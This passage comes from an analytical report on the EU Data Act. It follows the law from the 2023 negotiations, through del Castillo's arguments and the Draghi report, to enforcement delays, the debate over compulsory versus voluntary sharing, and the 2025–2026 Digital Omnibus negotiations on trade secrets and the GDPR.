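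The two positions are also partly compatible. Someone can prefer voluntary sharing between competitors and still think that a farmer who has paid for a tractor should have its data. The duty to share starts only when the user asks, and companies remain free to make other agreements. The European Parliament's *Compromise Amendment* (2023), which ITRE's main groups agreed on, stresses in a recital that voluntary data sharing should continue to develop. Del Castillo described the Data Act as completing a strategy that had begun with the voluntary system of the Data Governance Act.

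### The objection that Europe lacks champions

Marie Dauchy, speaking for the far-right Identity and Democracy group, disagreed with the whole approach. She said the important question was why European giants did not control the data, not whether enough of it was circulating. In her view, American technology companies had grown out of state intervention, skills and massive investment, and the Data Act would create only marginal opportunities.

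Del Castillo had accepted part of this in her opening speech when she pointed to stronger industrial investment in the United States. She defined sovereignty largely as the capacity to compete and innovate, and argued that the Data Act would strengthen both. Her argument does not explain where the investment would come from. Dauchy's point is strongest for general-purpose AI, where computing power is a major cost and tractor data adds little. It is weaker for a repair firm that has the engineers and software but can't get data from its customers' machines, because more investment would not give it that access.

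### Negotiations and final votes

Agence Europe reported that the Left group abstained in the March 2023 plenary vote because it considered the text weak on privacy. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 27 June 2023.

The final law differs from Parliament's position or del Castillo's stated aims in several ways:

- **Personal data in emergencies.** Parliament wanted to limit public bodies to non-personal data. Breton had warned that this would make access in a crisis considerably harder. The final law allows them to request personal data in an emergency if non-personal data is not enough.
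- **Payment.** Del Castillo had wanted companies to recover at least their costs when they shared data with authorities in a crisis. Under the final law, medium-sized and large companies must provide emergency data free of charge.
- **Scope.** The final recital on scope names raw and pre-processed data and gives examples such as temperature and pressure. The corresponding recitals in ITRE's text were less specific, so the result is closer to the distinction in del Castillo's op-ed.

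The Council and the Parliament were both concerned with protection against competitors. A Council of the European Union (2023) working document from January already contained a ban on passing data to third parties to develop competing products. The European Parliament's *Parliament backs plans for better access to, and use of, data* credits MEPs with securing a clear definition of trade secrets and trade secret holders.

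Parliament approved the final text on 9 November 2023 by 481 votes to 31, with 71 abstentions. The share in favour was just over 82%, up from 79% in March. The Council adopted the law on 27 November, according to Hunton's *European Parliament Adopts Final Version of the Data Act* (2023). Most of the law's provisions began to apply on 12 September 2025.

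## After the Draghi report, 2024 to 2026: data among other conditions, and the law in use

In September 2024, a year before the Data Act began to apply, Mario Draghi published the report on European competitiveness that the Commission's president had requested. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, presented it to Parliament on 17 September. According to the European Parliament's *Draghi to MEPs* (2024), he told members that the EU had to close the innovation gap with the United States and China, link decarbonisation with competitiveness, and become more secure and less dependent on others.

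In the debate that followed, del Castillo agreed with Draghi that technology largely explains why Europe is less productive than the United States, according to the EPP Group's *Pilar del Castillo* (2024), a Spanish-language account of her speech. She said Europe had to provide 5G and 6G networks and access to industrial data, which she again described as heavily underused. She called data the "main nutrient" of digital technologies. On 24 October she spoke in a debate on the skills gap, according to Parltrack's *2 Plenary speeches of Pilar DEL CASTILLO VERA*.

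### Data in the "Three Pillars" op-ed

In her January 2025 op-ed, del Castillo names digital innovation, digital infrastructure and skills as the three "decisive pillars". Data is not one of them, but near the end she adds that a competitive Europe "also depends on unlocking the full potential of Data".

Del Castillo holds that AI cannot do without data, but she also calls high-performance computing "essential for developing and training advanced AI models". "Foundation" is therefore too strong a word for what she argues here, if it means the one thing on which everything else rests. Data and computing can both be necessary while only one is in short supply, and in that case adding more of the other would not help.

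She is more specific about the other conditions than about data, for which she relies on the Data Act alone. She cites a Commission estimate that Europe needs at least €200 billion more to pay for 5G and 6G coverage. She wants SMEs and start-ups to have easier access to supercomputers, describes semiconductors as a European weakness and supports an EU-wide policy for buying cloud services.

One of her infrastructure proposals could even reduce the data available to others. She wants more edge computing, which lowers costs and delays by processing data in or near the machine and sending less of it to the cloud. But a factory press that analyses its own vibrations may discard the measurements and send its manufacturer only an alarm. The Data Act's duty to share would then not cover those measurements.

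Del Castillo does not appear to have commented publicly on the Data Union Strategy or the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's two main data initiatives of 2025. Other EPP members have, but she may not agree with them, particularly about changing a law she negotiated.

### Data compared with computing, capital and skills

The European Commission published the Data Union Strategy in November 2025 and called data scarcity a "structural bottleneck for innovation". It cited a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the datasets used to train language models double in size about every six months, and studies suggesting that public training data could run out between 2026 and 2032. In the same passage, the Commission said the challenge was both to make good datasets available and to give companies the computing power to process them.

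A shortage of public text is a weak explanation of Europe's position in general-purpose models, because American and Chinese developers face it too. Draghi's report points to other causes. About 70% of foundation models, the large models on which developers build many applications, had come from the United States since 2017, and three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud market. Close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 and later worth over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi estimated that Europe needs an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, although this also covers energy and defence.

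Smaller European languages are an exception, since a model trained on little Maltese text will write Maltese badly. The Commission plans to collect more text in these languages and says that 477 billion tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes, are already available. It calls this amount "comparable to leading AI training datasets", which is generous, since Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many.

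The case for data is much stronger for industrial models. The Commission gives the example of a company that wants to predict failures in electric vehicles but cannot get enough sensor data, because manufacturers worry about trade secrets, privacy and competition. More computing power would not solve this company's problem.

The Commission's solution is a data lab, a facility that helps companies pool and prepare data for AI. It could train the model without moving the data out of the manufacturers' systems, convert different sensor formats to a common standard and advise on the Data Act. Participation is voluntary. Draghi had similarly proposed that "model training should be fed with data freely contributed by multiple EU companies" in the same sector. Both ideas are closer to the pools of the 2020 data strategy than to the Data Act's right of access.

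Draghi also wanted to protect such pools from antitrust enforcement. Companies fear that pooling will break competition law, because competitors that exchange detailed production data may learn enough about each other's costs and output to coordinate prices. A right of access does not remove that fear, and the Commission has promised separate guidance.

Public funding for data pooling has been modest. The Commission invested €336 million in 14 common data spaces between 2021 and 2024, an average of €24 million each, and says the main challenge now is scaling them up. Future funding will favour sectors such as health, energy and mobility. The Commission considers manufacturing mature enough to move to "market-driven models", although factories are central to del Castillo's case for industrial data.

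Regulation, including data law, is a further obstacle. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. At a meeting in July 2025, companies of all sizes welcomed the Data Act's uniform rules but complained of overlapping laws and uneven enforcement, according to a European Commission summary (2025). Industry representatives also reported problems with data quality and with making different systems work together, which take skilled staff to fix.

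No one seems to have estimated how much each of these conditions contributes to Europe's lag. The evidence fits a narrower version of del Castillo's claim, in which data is often the main constraint on specialised industrial models but seldom the main reason Europe has few leading general-purpose ones.

### The Data Act since September 2025

Each member state has to appoint an authority and set penalties before it can enforce the Data Act fully. Many were late, according to the February 2026 survey *Data Act across the EU*.

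Germany, the EU's largest manufacturing economy, took more than eight months. Its implementing law came into force on 30 May 2026 and put the federal network regulator in charge (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Before then, a German repair firm that could not get a machine's data could go to court but had no designated authority to complain to. The government planned 19.3 posts for this work at the regulator and 17.1 at the federal data protection commissioner, according to the German digital association Bitkom.

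Much of the regulator's early work has been explaining the law. The Bundesnetzagentur has published answers to common questions about what sellers must tell buyers, and a guide for organisations that want to become dispute settlement bodies. It scheduled an online event on data access for late September 2026, a year after the law began to apply.

Data intermediaries have also made a slow start. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, issued its first label for a data intermediary on 16 November 2026 (*Press Releases*, 2026), more than three years after the Data Governance Act began to apply. Without intermediaries, an AI developer has to approach users one by one.

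It was also unclear at first how much data holders could charge for data. On 2 February 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on this "reasonable compensation", according to *The EU Data Act in practice* (2026) by the law firm Slaughter and May, which calls compensation one of the law's most contentious aspects.

No authority appears to have published how many users have requested data, how many requests data holders have refused or how many fines companies have paid. There is also no measured effect on productivity or the number of AI products. The €270 billion is still a forecast for 2028, and the delays in enforcement make it harder to reach.

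Even a count of requests would need careful interpretation. Thousands of farmers may get their data without making a formal request if a manufacturer adds a download button to its app, while customers whose manufacturer ignores them may each ask several times.

A design obligation also took effect in September 2026, as Digital Watch's *Data Act now in force, more data sharing in EU* notes. Manufacturers must now design new connected products so that users can access the data easily and, where relevant and technically feasible, directly. The effect will build slowly because industrial machines last a long time. If farmers replace one tractor in 20 each year, tractors designed under this rule will make up about 5% of those in use by September 2027 and 25% by September 2031. Owners of older tractors can still ask the data holder for readily available data.

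### The dispute over compulsory sharing

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, wants to end the Data Act's general duty to share data. In February 2026 it asked for an Act that is "voluntary by default" and builds on codes of conduct for each sector (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). In *The Data Act is creating doors that no company is knocking on*, its director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), argued that companies must build and maintain technical interfaces for hypothetical users while hostile states look for ways into connected devices.

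The security concern is reasonable, since attackers can target every additional interface. How much risk an interface adds depends on how well the manufacturer builds it, and most connected machines already send data over a network. The Data Act also allows companies to restrict access that would undermine the security requirements the law sets for a product and seriously endanger people.

Her economic evidence is weaker. She writes that forced sharing puts 65 million jobs and 47.9% of the EU's GDP at risk, but those figures are totals for industries that rely heavily on intellectual property, not estimates of the losses sharing would cause. She also doesn't say how many companies have asked for data, so the claim in her title is as untested as the benefits the Commission forecast.

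Bonefeld-Dahl is right that companies already share data when it suits them, but a voluntary code gives a manufacturer little reason to share data when withholding it protects its maintenance business. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal resembles the amendment on voluntary sharing that del Castillo signed in 2020, before the Commission reported finding no clear effect from earlier voluntary measures.

Other businesses defend the law. In September 2025, business associations, including representatives of SMEs, urged the Commission to resist "increasing pressure to undermine its core provisions". FIA Region I, the European federation of motoring clubs, published their appeal as a *Joint Statement* (2025). The associations valued the right to pass data to third parties and the protection from unfair contract terms. Companies that repair or insure machines, or build software for them, need data that someone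 else controls, so they have more to gain from the duty to share it than manufacturers do.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, largely sides with the critics. Its *Digital Omnibus* recommends limiting compulsory sharing to strictly necessary cases, such as public emergencies or the protection of workers' and fundamental rights, and encouraging voluntary sharing elsewhere. Read literally, this recommendation would not cover del Castillo's farmer, who wants the data to manage water better.

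European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, objects from the other direction. Its *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) opposes giving data holders more reasons to refuse to share data and calls for an independent authority to review refusals quickly. EDRi also questions the assumption, shared by del Castillo and the Commission, that making more data available will create value. It points out that the Commission has not defined what value it expects or who would receive it. This objection has force because the same tractor data could lower a farmer's repair bill or help an insurer raise the farmer's premium.

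### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, only ten weeks after the Data Act began to apply. It kept the user's basic right to data but proposed several changes around it:

- The Data Act would absorb the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive on public-sector data and a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data.
- Data intermediaries would have lighter duties, and registration would become voluntary.
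- Public authorities could require data from companies only in connection with public emergencies, whereas they can now also do so for some other public tasks.
- Some cloud contracts signed by 12 September 2025 would escape most of the rules that make it easier to change provider.

The merger is meant to simplify the law. But member states found inconsistent definitions and obligations in the combined text, Stieffatre reported in *EU27 tackle amending Data Act and texts merged by digital simplification package*.

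The most important change for AI developers is that a data holder could also refuse access if there were a high risk of its trade secrets leaking unlawfully to companies in, or controlled from, countries with weaker legal protection. For example, a start-up in Valencia might want a customer's machine data to train a maintenance model. If an investor from such a country controlled the start-up, the machine's manufacturer could argue that the investor might obtain its secrets, even if the start-up had signed a confidentiality agreement.

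In June 2026, the institutions were far apart on this point, as Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes:

| Text | When a data holder could refuse to share trade secrets |
|---|---|
| Data Act now | Serious economic damage is highly likely despite protective measures |
| Commission proposal | Also when there is a high risk of a leak to countries with weaker protection |
| Council draft, 22 June | As the Commission proposed, with guidance on how to prove the risks |
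| Parliament's legal affairs committee, draft | As in the Data Act now, with guidance |
| Parliament's internal market committee, draft | Only for a specific risk that safeguards cannot control, with a fast review of each refusal |
| Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees, joint draft | No amendment to the Commission's wording |

Member states disagreed over trade secrets. Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Austria and Portugal wanted stronger protection for them, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Czechia objected in comments to the Council of the European Union that the draft made the exemptions widely applicable and so undermined the Data Act's main principles. Czech business representatives disagreed with their government and called for trade secrets to be completely excluded from the law, in a paper published by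 the industry confederation SP ČR (2026).

A complete exclusion would encourage a manufacturer to call as much of its data secret as it could. It would no longer have to show that sharing would cause harm, so a user who disagreed would have to argue that the data was not a secret. The Commission's narrower change keeps the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but a small company may still struggle to challenge a claim that the data is at risk of leaking abroad.

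The Omnibus would also amend the GDPR, which matters for datasets that mix industrial and personal data, such as a delivery van's engine log. The Commission wanted to clarify when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, stops being personal for the company that receives it. The Council decided to leave the definition of personal data unchanged and add rules on pseudonymisation instead, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). It would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, but people would have a right to object. This could make the van's log easier for a developer to use, although the driver would have less control over it than if consent were required.

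### Where the negotiations stand

Two committees lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the EPP Group, is rapporteur for ITRE, and Marina Kaljurand, who succeeded del Castillo as chair of the European Internet Forum, is rapporteur for the civil liberties committee. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) reports in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* that transparency groups asked ITRE to withdraw Salla's appointment because she had lobbied for Meta against EU digital rules. The rapporteurs' joint draft of June 2026 includes new rules on data intermediaries and more oversight under the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

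The data proposal has moved more slowly than the companion changes to the AI Act, which Parliament approved in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the data proposal on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

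Trilogues can begin only after that, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that its heads of government set in March. In June, several national industry confederations asked the Council not to rush, arguing that time pressure had left legal questions unresolved in the original Data Act. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the 2023 rules on trade secrets remain in force, and manufacturers must design new machines for data access without knowing on what grounds they will be able to refuse it.
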